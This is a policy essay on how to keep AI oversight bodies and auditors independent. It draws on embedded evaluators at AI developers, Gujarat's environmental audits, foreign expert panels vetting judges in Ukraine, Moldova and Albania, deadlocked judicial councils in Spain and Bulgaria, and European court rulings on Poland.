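Two companies have let outside evaluators work inside the company, which no American law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

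In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The Illinois rule on financial interests would allow OpenAI, but not Anthropic, to hire Goodfire as an auditor, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025.

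| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer | METR, mainly from donations |
| Who releases the report | The auditor, to the plant and regulator | The auditor, to the plant and regulator | The developer | METR |
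| Who may redact it | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, on listed grounds | Anthropic, narrowly |

METR has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Its first results from inside Anthropic, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, are encouraging. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. It needed internal data to make either judgement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, but readers have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

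METR's position is weaker than that of bank examiners, who are public officials with a legal right to be inside the bank. Anthropic could end METR's access. Even legal rights do not always protect examiners from the influence of the people around them. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, said that the Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The Fed denied it.

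The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled. With four weeks to choose, they will probably pick firms they already know.

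### Private auditors in place of independent agencies

Wilf-Townsend argues that private auditors could supply some of the independence that American agencies lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president cannot directly dismiss a private auditor's leaders. Politicians would be involved only occasionally, such as when a licence came up for renewal, and long contracts would make this rarer.

Auditors could also help outsiders judge the government's claims. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, and said the order did not explain the security concern. The public had to weigh a government claim based on undisclosed evidence against the company's self-interested reply. An independent auditor who had tested the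 models could have given a third view.

Auditors are more useful for getting information than for acting on it. They can report that a model is dangerous, but a president who controls the agencies still decides whether to stop its release. A president can also pressure an auditor's client, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under the Illinois rules, a developer unhappy with its auditor can hire another. Such auditors depend less on the president than an agency would but much more on the industry, so they are a poor substitute for an agency when the president and the industry both want weak oversight.

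Credit rating agencies paid by the borrowers they rate are the usual warning about conflicts of interest. Their generous ratings of mortgage investments contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its client-facing team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by borrowers and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

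Relying on a few private AI auditors with reputations to protect may not be enough to ensure reliable audits. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but they note that very concentrated American markets have still produced unreliable reports when regulators did not supervise them. Good credit ratings were also valuable because financial rules let banks and funds treat highly rated debt as safe. Some proposals for AI would similarly limit the legal liability of companies that pass an audit, which would give them a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Developers covered by the Illinois act have less to gain from leniency because the act offers no such reward.

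In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board, rather than borrowers, choose the agencies that rate certain new securities. Negotiators replaced this with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues published evidence from Gujarat that a similar change, combined with checks and fixed fees, makes auditors more honest.

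## Outside experts who screen candidates

A random draw stops a developer from choosing its own auditor, but someone still has to decide which auditors are honest enough to enter the draw, and that person can be captured too. Ukraine, Moldova and Albania faced this problem with their judges. Reformers there trusted no domestic body to pick honest candidates, so they brought in foreign experts. In Ukraine and Moldova, these experts sat on the panels that could reject a candidate, while in Albania they monitored panels of Albanians.

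### Ukraine's anti-corruption court

In 2018 Ukraine created the High Anti-Corruption Court to try senior officials. The High Qualification Commission of Judges, the state body that selects judges, ran the competition for the court's 39 seats. A new six-member panel, the Public Council of International Experts, then checked the candidates. International organisations nominated all six members, who needed at least five years' experience judging or prosecuting corruption cases abroad.

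Any three experts could force a joint session with the commission about a candidate. To stay in the competition, the candidate then needed a majority of the two bodies combined, including at least three of the six experts. With a full commission of 16, that meant 12 of 22 votes. Four experts could therefore block any candidate, however the commission voted. Sir Anthony Hooper, the retired English judge who chaired the panel, called this "an effective veto" in Ukrinform's *Competition to High Anticorruption Court*.

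The experts challenged 49 of the 113 candidates. Three withdrew before their sessions, 39 lost the vote and seven passed. The president appointed 38 judges in April 2019.

Experts who have only a veto cannot make up for a shortage of good candidates. A critic quoted in Kyiv Post's *Foreigners nominated to help in selection of anti-graft court judges* warned that if the commission put forward only loyalists, it would not matter whom the experts blocked. In the next competition, which opened in 2023, only seven of 238 applicants for 25 seats passed the exams. The experts challenged all seven, and two survived.

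The third competition went better. According to the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine's *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026), 205 people applied for 23 seats and 73 passed the exams. The experts challenged all 73, and 22 got through.

### The Ethics Council

Ukraine applied the same idea to its judicial council, the High Council of Justice, in 2021. The Ethics Council screens candidates, and then parliament, the president, the judges' congress and other bodies choose among them. Three of the Ethics Council's first six members were serving or retired judges proposed by Ukraine's Council of Judges, and foreign donors to judicial reform proposed the other three.

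The Ethics Council also had to review the High Council's sitting members. Most of them resigned in February 2022. Legal experts told the Kyiv Independent that resigning would let some of them escape responsibility for alleged wrongdoing (*Most members of main judicial body to resign over reform*). The High Council then had too few members to act until January 2023.

A decision needs a majority of the members present, including at least two of the three foreign nominees. If the vote is tied twice, the side with at least two foreign votes wins. A candidate supported only by the three foreign members therefore passes after the second tie, but a candidate supported by all three Ukrainian members and one foreign member does not, despite winning four to two. Ihor Kovbas was left without a decision in April 2023 because a majority supported him but two foreign members did not. He passed in another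 competition six months later.

Most of the figures below come from *Competition Commissions with the Participation of International (Foreign) Experts* (2026), a study of these panels up to late 2025 by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Ukrainian think tank. The 2026 figures come from the High Qualification Commission.

| Panel | Foreign nominees | Candidates decided on | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
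| Anti-corruption court, 2019 | 6 of 6 | 46 challenged | 7 |
| Anti-corruption court, 2025 | 6 of 6 | 7 challenged | 2 |
| Anti-corruption court, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 73 challenged, including withdrawals | 22 |
| Ethics Council, 2021–2025 | 3 of 6 | 141 | 59 |
| Panel for the High Qualification Commission, 2022–2025 | 3 of 6 | 72 interviewed | 36 |
| Panel for the Constitutional Court, to 2025 | 3 of 6 | 91 | 37 |

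The appointing bodies chose 16 of the 59 people whom the Ethics Council passed.

### When the mandates ran out

Ukraine's laws treat the foreign members as temporary. The panel that selects members of the High Qualification Commission lost its three foreign members on 1 June 2025. Their seats go to nominees of the prosecutors' council, the bar council and the academy of legal sciences, while the Council of Judges keeps the other three. Transparency International Ukraine's *CSOs urge to preserve and continue the involvement of international experts* objected that unreformed bodies would now pick the people who choose the commission. The Ethics Council's next members will come from the same institutions.

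One bill would have kept the foreign experts on the commission's panel for three more years. Another, on "the Restoration of State Sovereignty", would have removed foreigners from all such panels. Both were still in committee at the end of November 2025. The commission's current members took office in June 2023, and the next group is due to start in June 2027, so the gap will matter most over the coming months.

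The anti-corruption panel lasted longer because the International Monetary Fund, a lender to Ukraine, insisted. The panel's term was due to end in late 2024, but Ukraine had promised the Fund an extension, according to UNN's *The Council extended the term of office*. Parliament extended the term by 18 months, to May 2026, just long enough to finish the third competition.

Even the end date can be unclear. In November 2026 Кузьменко (2026), a judge and deputy member of the Constitutional Court panel, was still discussing in *Чи можуть члени першого складу дорадчої групи експертів мати різні строки повноважень?* whether the panel's first members could have terms of different lengths. That month the court's acting chair had turned to the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which responded with *Ukraine*, an urgent note on keeping the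 court working despite its vacancies.

### Moldova

Moldova began what it called pre-vetting in April 2022. A commission of three Moldovans and three foreigners checked the ethical and financial integrity of every candidate for the councils that govern judges and prosecutors. A candidate failed if the commission had serious doubts that the candidate could not dispel.

At one point, five of the 23 judges still competing for the Superior Council of Magistracy had passed the screening, 14 had failed and four were waiting for a result, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Pre-Vetting Commission*. When judges met in April 2023 to elect their six members of the council, they could fill only four seats.

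Many candidates who failed the screening appealed in court. Moldova 1's *Pre-Vetting Commission announces how many applicants for membership of the SCM* reports 22 appeals from the 40 candidates for the SCM, and the first two failed. On 1 August 2023 the Supreme Court of Justice cancelled 21 rejections across both councils and ordered the commission to evaluate those candidates again, according to Moldpres' *Supreme Court of Justice noted legality issues on Pre-Vetting Commission's decisions*. In the second round the commission heard witnesses for the first time, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Between “insignificant” violations and “expressions of solidarity between family members”*.

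A commission that can end a career without hearing witnesses deserves strict review, whatever the reviewers' motives. Supporters of vetting could suspect that the courts were protecting their own, because most of the Supreme Court's permanent judges had resigned that February as parliament prepared to vet them too. Moldova nevertheless extended vetting to the Supreme Court in July 2023 and to judges and prosecutors in key posts in mid-2024, so three processes ran at once, according to Human Rights Action's *Presentation on Lessons from the Pre-Vetting Process in the Republic of Moldova* (2024). In a later round for the judicial council, two of five candidates from civil society passed, Moldova 1 reported.

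### Albania

Under a constitutional reform of 2016, Albania vetted all of its roughly 800 judges and prosecutors. Each had to account for their assets, show that they had no improper ties to organised crime and demonstrate professional competence. An Albanian commission decided first, and an Albanian appeal chamber reviewed its decisions. Foreign judges and prosecutors in the International Monitoring Operation, which the European Commission led, could see the files, submit findings and recommend an appeal. They had no vote, but if the Albanian official responsible for appeals did not follow a recommendation to appeal, that official had to explain why in writing.

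By the time the commission finished at the end of 2024, roughly three in five of those vetted had left through dismissal, resignation or the end of their mandates. Replacements came slowly. The Constitutional Court had too few judges to decide cases for most of 2018 to 2020, and the High Court, with only a handful of its 19 judges left, built up a backlog of more than 30,000 cases. The shortage also stalled the selection by lot meant to help refill the Constitutional Court.

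Altina Xhoxhaj, a Constitutional Court judge, lost her post in 2018, largely over how she had accounted for a flat. In *Xhoxhaj v. Albania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of her rights to a fair hearing and to respect for private life. The Court accepted that once the vetting bodies had found a problem with her assets, Albania could require her to prove that she had acquired them lawfully. It also accepted her lifetime ban from the justice system. But it stressed that the process was exceptional and responded to an urgent need to fight corruption, so the judgment gives little support to a government that wants to make such powers routine.

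The Court accepted the vetting scheme but not every result, and two later applicants won their cases. In *Besnik Cani v. Albania* (2022), it found a violation because a member of the appeal chamber, which reviewed other officials' fitness for office, had not met the legal conditions for his own appointment. In *Sevdari v. Albania*, also in 2022, it held that dismissing a prosecutor had been disproportionate.

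### Did the screening work?

The best evidence is the new judges' record. In 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption court heard 114 criminal cases and convicted 154 people, according to Transparency International Ukraine. In May 2026 Andriy Yermak, who had until recently been President Zelensky's chief of staff, appeared there in a money-laundering case. Albania's special prosecutors, who also had to pass vetting, have charged powerful people on both sides, which captured institutions rarely do. The accused include a former prime minister and a former president from the opposition, as well as the governing party's mayor of Tirana.

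The court's record has weak spots. In the year to June 2026, its appeal chamber changed or overturned 43% of the verdicts it reviewed, and 22 people escaped criminal liability because time limits had expired, up from 13 the year before. Transparency International Ukraine blames the expired cases mainly on the law on time limits. More importantly, the court also differs from ordinary courts in its narrow remit and in the specialised investigators who bring it cases. No similar court without foreign screening exists, so nobody can say how much of its record is due to the experts.

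The panels made mistakes both in passing candidates and in rejecting them. The first chair of the reformed High Qualification Commission had passed a panel with foreign members, but resigned in 2024 amid doubts about whether he held Russian citizenship. The Ethics Council rejected Larysa Holnyk, a judge known for reporting a bribe offer, because of two Facebook posts, although it had no doubts about her on any other indicator. It also rejected Roman Yaromenok over two disciplinary penalties more than ten years old, then passed another former prosecutor who also had two penalties. The panel for the Constitutional Court later passed Yaromenok twice. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives lists more cases where panels agreed about a candidate than where they contradicted each other, but a rejection matters enough to make the contradictions serious.

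Rejected candidates have little recourse. In 2022 the panel for the High Qualification Commission rejected 237 of 301 applicants without interviewing them or giving reasons. Rejected candidates have also struggled to persuade the Supreme Court that a panel's decision is final and therefore open to appeal. Even a successful appeal changes nothing in practice, according to Якуша (2026) in *Чи здатні іноземні експерти ефективно оцінювати суддів в Україні*. In August 2026 a candidate for the Constitutional Court tried to disqualify the foreign members of its panel, and the panel itself rejected the request (Судово-юридична газета, *ДГЕ відхилила відвід міжнародних експертів, заявлений кандидатом на посаду судді КСУ*, 2026).

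Zhernakov (2026), in *Ukraine must preserve system that took one of its most powerful men*, answers the sovereignty objection by arguing that the experts work under Ukrainian law and that Ukrainian institutions make the final choice. Zhernakov co-founded an organisation that campaigns for judicial reform. The argument holds for appointments but not for rejections, since no Ukrainian institution can choose a candidate the panel has failed. Still, the foreigners were less severe than the objection implies. In four recorded cases, Ukrainian members of the Ethics Council formally dissented from decisions the foreign votes had settled, and in three of them the foreigners had let the candidate through.

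The panels' dependence on donors is harder to answer. For most of these panels, organisations qualify to nominate experts by having given Ukraine aid. Donors can also pay for the panels' staff, and Sweden funded both the Agency's study and Transparency International Ukraine's monitoring. The United States supplied eight of the 27 foreign experts who served up to late 2025, more than any other country, and closed its aid agency that year. The Agency recommends that Ukraine pay for the panels itself, with donors filling gaps only during martial law.

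The panels probably kept out many people with wealth they could not explain, and some of the judges and prosecutors who passed have acted independently. Vetting an entire judiciary at once, as Albania did, cost far more than screening candidates for a few dozen posts.

### Foreign members on AI bodies

A six-member panel could screen candidates for the few key posts in an AI oversight body, mainly the director and board members. Three of the panel's members would come from partner countries' institutes or scientific academies. Under a simpler version of the Ukrainian rule, a candidate would need at least four votes to pass, including two from foreign members. The panel would check candidates' shares, job offers, consulting fees and past employers. It should publish its standards and give reasons for every rejection, and a court should be able to order a new evaluation by different members.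 Candidates should disclose past jobs with developers so that any conflicts can be managed, but the panel should reject them only for current interests or concealment.

Foreign members would protect an AI oversight body less well than they protected Ukraine's courts. A retired British judge had no career prospects in Kyiv, but an AI researcher from London may hope to work for the same American companies as a colleague in Washington, since those companies recruit in both cities. Allied governments also have their own developers to protect, or depend on American ones. Foreign members would therefore guard against capture by the domestic government better than capture by the industry, and they would need the same financial checks as the candidates.

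In the United States, courts would probably strike down a binding foreign veto over the appointment of a federal official, because the Constitution specifies who may appoint officers. A foreign panel there could only advise. Britain's Parliament could create a binding veto by statute. Countries without a leading AI developer would gain most, because foreign members could also bring expertise those countries lack. But they have less reason to accept a foreign veto than Ukraine and Moldova did, because they have no equivalent of the EU membership and loans that persuaded those two countries.

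Foreign institutes can also check an institute's results instead of screening its candidates. Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It too dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over its members. Its most useful work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. This could expose an institute that had softened its findings, much as the engineers' repeat measurements exposed Gujarat's auditors.

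So far, though, joint testing has been easiest where little is secret. The network used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, for its first exercise. The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and published the results, which they could do because the companies agreed.

Since then, more of the work has become secret. The American review of models' hacking abilities is classified, and most foreign members could not attend it. Of the network's ten founding members, only Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, the closest intelligence-sharing alliance. Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, although the British institute was testing one of them by July.

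Ukraine found partial ways around secrecy. The Ethics Council stopped broadcasting its interviews after Russia's full-scale invasion, then published the recordings in 2023. The Agency also wants limits on what panel members can see about candidates serving in the army. An AI body could similarly have foreign members screen the director and review testing methods, neither of which requires classified results, while national staff with security clearance ran the secret tests. It could publish old test results once the danger had passed.

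The expiry dates for foreign experts are the part of Ukraine's system least worth copying. Its laws removed the experts on a fixed date, whether or not the institutions that took over their seats had improved. An AI law could instead keep the foreign seats until parliament votes to end them.

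## Deadlock and expired terms

Ukraine's foreign experts had to leave on a fixed date, but on many judicial councils, members whose terms have ended stay until successors arrive. If choosing successors requires a three-fifths or two-thirds vote in parliament, a minority that likes the old members can keep them by refusing to agree. Such deadlock kept Spain's old council in place for five and a half years, and as of early December 2026 it had kept Bulgaria's in place for more than four.

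### Spain's blocked renewal

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary consists of the president of the Supreme Court, who chairs it, and 20 other members. Each of the two chambers of parliament elects ten of these members by a three-fifths majority. The five-year terms of the members elected in 2013 ended on 4 December 2018.

A three-fifths majority in Congress, the lower house, requires 210 of 350 seats. After the 2023 election, the governing Socialists and the conservative People's Party (PP) together held 257, according to Swissinfo. Without the PP, the Socialists would have needed almost every other party, from Catalan separatists to the far-right Vox. The PP also had a majority in the Senate, so nobody could renew the council without the PP's agreement.

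The PP gained most from the delay. Parliament had elected the old council when the PP had an absolute majority, and conservatives outnumbered progressives on it. For more than two years after its term ended, it kept choosing Supreme Court judges, who can serve until they retire. The parties had nearly agreed on a new council in November 2018, but the deal collapsed after the press published a message in which a PP senator boasted that his party would control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber from behind the scenes.

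The PP defended its refusal on principle, saying that judges should elect the council's 12 judge members and that this reform should come before any renewal. The Venice Commission has since supported peer election for those 12 seats, with parliament electing the rest by qualified majority. But the PP had kept election by parliament in its own 2013 reform, when it could have changed the rule without other parties' support. The European Commission recommended renewing the council first and starting the reform immediately afterwards, according to its statement on the eventual agreement.

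### The 2021 law

In March 2021 Spain's governing majority passed a law that barred the judicial council from making senior appointments, including that of the Supreme Court's president, after its term expired and until parliament renewed it. The law's preamble starts from the five-year term that the constitution sets (BOE, 2021).

Vacant posts then went unfilled. The law provides for 79 Supreme Court judges, and 17 had left through retirement, death or resignation in the two years before the ban, according to *Informe falta de cobertura de las vacantes TS* (2021). At that rate the court would lose a little over a tenth of its judges each year. Crónica Económica later reported that 30.3% of the Supreme Court's posts were vacant, and that 87 posts were vacant across the senior courts. The employment chamber had six of its 13 judges.

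The ban removed the PP's chance to benefit from further appointments by a friendly council, but the two sides took another three years to end the deadlock. The deadlock hurt litigants waiting for judgments and the judges who remained, while the party leaders who could have ended it lost very little.

The government needed an exception to the 2021 ban on appointments by an expired council in 2022, when it and the council were each due to choose two of the Constitutional Court's 12 judges. That July parliament gave the expired council back the power to name its two. The Constitutional Court upheld the 2021 ban in its *Sentencia 128/2023* (2023), on a challenge from Vox, and the 2022 exception in its *Sentencia 139/2024* (2024), on a challenge from the PP. By then the court included the two judges the council had named under that exception.

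### The Brussels deal

In December 2023 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, agreed to ask the European Commission to mediate, and talks began in January. Sánchez then threatened to lower the threshold to an absolute majority, which the Socialists could have reached without the PP, according to Catalan News' *Socialists and PP agree to renew Spain's top judicial body*. The two parties signed an agreement in Brussels on 25 June 2024, with Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová present.

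Each party chose ten names, according to The Corner's *Government and opposition reach agreement on renewal of General Council*. The new members needed 12 votes to elect a president, so neither side could elect one alone, and they did not do so until September. They had six months to propose a new way of electing the judge members, but could not agree on one and sent parliament two proposals. The European Commission (2025) found that the council was filling top judicial posts again and that Spain had taken "certain steps" towards the reform.

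It is hard to say whether the mediation or the threat mattered more, since both came to a head in the same weeks. The Commission could give each side a way to concede without appearing to yield to the other, but it had no power to impose a result. The deal ended the deadlock, but it gave each large party ten seats, which does little to change a council that Martínez Alarcón (2026) describes as party property. If Spain keeps the same rule, either party will be able to block the next renewal, due in 2029.

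### Bulgaria's expired council

Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council has 25 members. Parliament elects 11, and magistrates elect another 11 (six judges, four prosecutors and one investigator). The prosecutor general and the heads of the two highest courts hold the other three seats automatically. Parliament needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, 160 of 240, to elect its 11.

The term of Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council ended on 3 October 2022. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian Parliament elects 11 members of Supreme Judicial Council* (2026) explains that eight elections in five years produced fragmented, short-lived parliaments with little interest in electing new members. The deadlock did not require any single party to plan it, though some had reason to welcome it. Critics often accuse the old council of being under the influence of Delyan Peevski, a party leader whom the United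 States has sanctioned for corruption.

In December 2023 Bulgaria's parliament amended the constitution to replace the council with separate ones for judges and prosecutors. Judges elected by their peers would hold a majority on the judges' council. President Rumen Radev and 48 members of parliament challenged the amendments, and the Constitutional Court struck most of them down in *Decision No. 13* (2024). According to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, the court held that the changes it struck down required a Grand National Assembly, a special parliament elected to make the deepest constitutional changes. The old council therefore stayed in place after its term had expired.

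Parliament then limited what the expired council could do, as Spain had, but only after more than two years. A law of January 2025 stopped the council from choosing a prosecutor general or heads for the top courts, and capped acting appointments to those posts at six months. The acting prosecutor general, in office since June 2023, refused to leave when his six months ran out in July 2025, arguing that the cap did not apply to earlier appointments. Courts disagreed about whether he still held the post, which put the validity of his acts in doubt. He left in April 2026, two weeks after the Constitutional Court upheld the cap, according to the European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Bulgaria* (2026).

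In April 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out a general test in cases about the inspectorate that checks Bulgarian magistrates' integrity, whose term had ended in 2020. Under this test, members may serve past their terms only if a law expressly allows it, sets clear and precise limits, and ensures that the extension is temporary in practice. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then declared several of the inspectorate's acts void, but in November 2025 it ruled that the test did not cover the council.

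### The handover

Radev, the president who had challenged the amendments, led a new party to victory in the 2026 election and became prime minister. In June parliament set a deadline of 17 October for electing a new council. It also barred any council more than a year past its term from making appointments or long-term decisions (The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s MPs set firm October date to elect new SJC line-up* (2026)). Parliament filled all 11 seats on 20 November, a month late, with the votes of Radev's party and two opposition groups, which together had 168 members.

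The delay had already affected who would succeed the old members. According to Mediapool's *Съдиите избраха предизвестен ВСС след пуснат списък за гласуване* (2026), after a list of preferred candidates circulated, judges gave most of the seats they elect to court leaders who had risen quickly under the expired council. As in Georgia, a council that controls promotions can shape the electorate, and it has longer to do so when its replacement is late.

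The new members then had to wait. Sega's *Свикването на новия ВСС засега се отлага* (2026) reports that 17 elected members are enough for the new council to take over, but that lawyers could read the rule as applying only to an earlier handover. The justice minister has to call the first meeting, and in late November he called a meeting of the old council instead. The newspaper suspected that he was waiting for judges to rule on a challenge to the investigators' election. Meanwhile the old council had moved the son of one of its members to a comfortable post in the military prosecutor's office. Mediapool's *Правосъдният министър събира на среща новите членове на ВСС* (2026) reports that by 6 December the minister had invited the new members to an introductory meeting but still had not convened the council.

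### Who gains from each fallback

Any fallback rule determines what the parties get if they refuse to agree. A party that prefers that outcome to a compromise will refuse, so the rule has to be judged by which party is likely to prefer it.

| If parliament does not agree | Example | Who would want the deadlock | Does the rule reward them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old members stay with full powers | Bulgaria until 2025 | Whoever benefits from the old members | Yes |
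| Old members stay with fewer powers | Spain from 2021 | Whoever prefers empty posts to the other side's candidates | Partly |
| Terms end and seats stay empty | US National Labor Relations Board | Whoever wants the body to stop | Yes |
| Parliament votes again with a lower threshold | Montenegro | A majority that can reach only the lower threshold | Yes |
| A small commission chooses | Serbia | Whoever has friends on the commission | Often |
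| Another institution chooses | Germany's Constitutional Court | A party stronger in that institution | Sometimes |

Montenegro's parliament elects four lawyers to the judicial council by a two-thirds vote, or 54 of 81 seats. If that fails, it can vote again after a month, when three fifths, or 49 seats, is enough. A coalition with 50 seats can therefore elect its candidates alone by waiting a month. The lower threshold is still well above a simple majority, so this is a smaller concession than Poland's fallback. But the lower threshold doesn't guarantee a result. The same thresholds apply to Montenegro's Constitutional Court, which had too few judges to decide cases from September 2022 until February 2023.

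Under Serbia's 2022 constitutional amendments, parliament elects four of the 11 members of the High Judicial Council by a two-thirds majority. If parliament can't reach that majority, a five-member commission chooses by majority vote. Its members are the speaker of parliament, the heads of the Constitutional and Supreme Courts, the chief public prosecutor and the ombudsman. A governing party elects the speaker and the ombudsman without needing opposition votes, so it needs only one of the other three for a majority on the commission. It therefore has little reason to bargain with the opposition for two thirds.

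In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds vote. Since a constitutional amendment of December 2024, if one chamber fails to elect a judge in time, the other may do so. If a party with just over a third of the Bundestag, the lower house, blocked a candidate there, the state governments in the other chamber could fill the seat. But if the same party can block both chambers, the rule stops working and the sitting judge stays on. Albania's rule avoids this problem because the top-ranked candidate takes the seat.

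### Missing authorities and empty boards in AI

The EU AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce most of it. Most of the 27 missed the deadline. By March 2026 only about eight had named the single point of contact that the Act also requires. Later totals depend on whether they include governments that have announced an authority but not yet passed the law that gives it powers. Germany's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the next government's cabinet did not approve a bill naming the telecoms and energy regulator as an enforcement authority until February 2026.

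Some of these delays have ordinary causes, such as elections or rivalry between ministries. But delay also benefits governments that want light enforcement and the companies they would have to inspect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, citing the late naming of authorities as one reason. The delays in naming authorities matter less for the most advanced models, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises those itself.

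The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court, but that can take years. A default in the Act would have worked faster. For example, it could have given the powers to each country's data protection authority until the government named another body. A good default is one that the party able to cause the delay would dislike. Many governments would rather not leave AI to these authorities, some of which lack the staff, so ministers would have had a reason to act quickly.

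Vacancies at the US National Labor Relations Board can stall pending cases. The board has five seats and needs three members to decide anything, and members leave when their terms end. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed one member, which left two. Apart from brief periods when courts reinstated her, the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed new members that December. Its regional staff kept working, but if an employer lost before one of the board's judges and appealed, the board could not rule on the appeal.

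An AI licensing board would face the same problem. If developers may release a model whenever the board fails to act in time, they gain from vacancies. If they must wait for a decision, a president could hold back a disfavoured company by leaving seats empty. The law should therefore let the body's director make an interim decision, based on the staff's test results, that stands until the board can review it. This safeguard depends on someone filling the director's post, and CAISI has had only an acting director since July.

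Public pressure to fill the seats would also be weaker than it was in Spain. Unfilled courts produce litigants and judges who complain, while an AI body that stops testing leaves few people with an obvious grievance. Its law needs to settle the matter on the day a seat falls vacant:

1. A screening panel always keeps three approved candidates in reserve for each group of seats.
2. When a member's term ends, or a member leaves early, one of the three takes the seat that day. A public draw decides which.
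3. The appointing body has 60 days to choose someone else by its normal majority.
4. If it does not, the reserve member keeps the seat for the rest of the term.

The departing member cannot stay on, so nobody can keep an ally in office by refusing to vote. The result of the draw is hard to predict, which should make both sides more willing to compromise. A party could still prefer deadlock if it liked all three candidates, so no single party should control the panel. If the panel fails to update its list, the old list should remain valid. The new member should take office automatically, because even a successful election can stall, as in Bulgaria, while a minister decides when to call the council's first meeting.

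In the United States, the Constitution would probably rule out choosing federal officers with significant powers by lot. Congress could instead require a career deputy to take over on the day of a vacancy and give the president a deadline for nominating a successor. A president who wanted a weak body might be content with a weak deputy, so the law should set the same qualifications for both posts.

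## Courts, foreign pressure and professional resistance

A captured council seldom repairs itself, because its members owe their seats to those who captured it. Polish judges sought outside help after 2018, and theirs is the best-documented case of what such help can achieve. Two European courts ruled against the government, the EU fined it and withheld money, and other countries' councils expelled Poland's. The government made some concessions but kept control of the council.

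### The rulings on Poland's council

The EU's Court of Justice answers questions from national courts about EU law. In 2018 the labour chamber of Poland's Supreme Court asked it about the new Disciplinary Chamber, whose members had all been nominated by the captured council. The questions arose in the cases of three senior judges whom the government wanted to retire early.

In *A.K.* (November 2019) the Court of Justice set out a test. A court lacks independence if the circumstances of its creation, its characteristics and the way its members gained their posts could together give people legitimate doubts about its freedom from outside influence. The Court also listed what Polish judges should weigh when assessing the council's part in those appointments:

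- Parliament had cut short the previous members' terms.
- Parliament, and no longer other judges, chose the 15 judge members.
- There might have been irregularities in how some of them were chosen.
- The council's conduct in office might show whether it defended judges' independence.
- Candidates might or might not have an effective way to challenge its decisions in court.

No single item is decisive, so a government cannot pass the test by correcting just one. But the Court left it to national judges to apply the test to their own colleagues.

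The Supreme Court did so within weeks, ruling in December 2019 that the council was "dependent on the executive authorities" (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). Parliament responded with what critics called the muzzle law, which made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question one another's appointments. Judges who applied *A.K.* now risked punishment by the kind of body the test had called into question.

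The European Court of Human Rights addressed the same problem in *Reczkowicz* (July 2021). Joanna Reczkowicz, a barrister, had received a three-year suspension from practice, and the Disciplinary Chamber had dismissed her appeal. The court considered whether the appointment of the chamber's judges had manifestly broken domestic law, whether the breach affected a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, and whether Polish courts could remedy it. It found that the chamber was not a "tribunal established by law" and awarded her €15,000. Because the defect lay in the council's recommendation, the reasoning could cover every judge the council had recommended, and the court soon applied it to other chambers of Poland's Supreme Court.

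The same month, the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work and parts of the muzzle law. Poland did not comply fully, and from late 2021 it was fined €1 million a day. The Court halved the rate in April 2023, after Poland had replaced the chamber, and the fine ended with the final judgment that June. Poland refused to pay the total of about €556 million, so the European Commission deducted it from the country's EU funds. The fine probably helped to close the chamber, but Poland was also waiting for a far larger sum from the EU.

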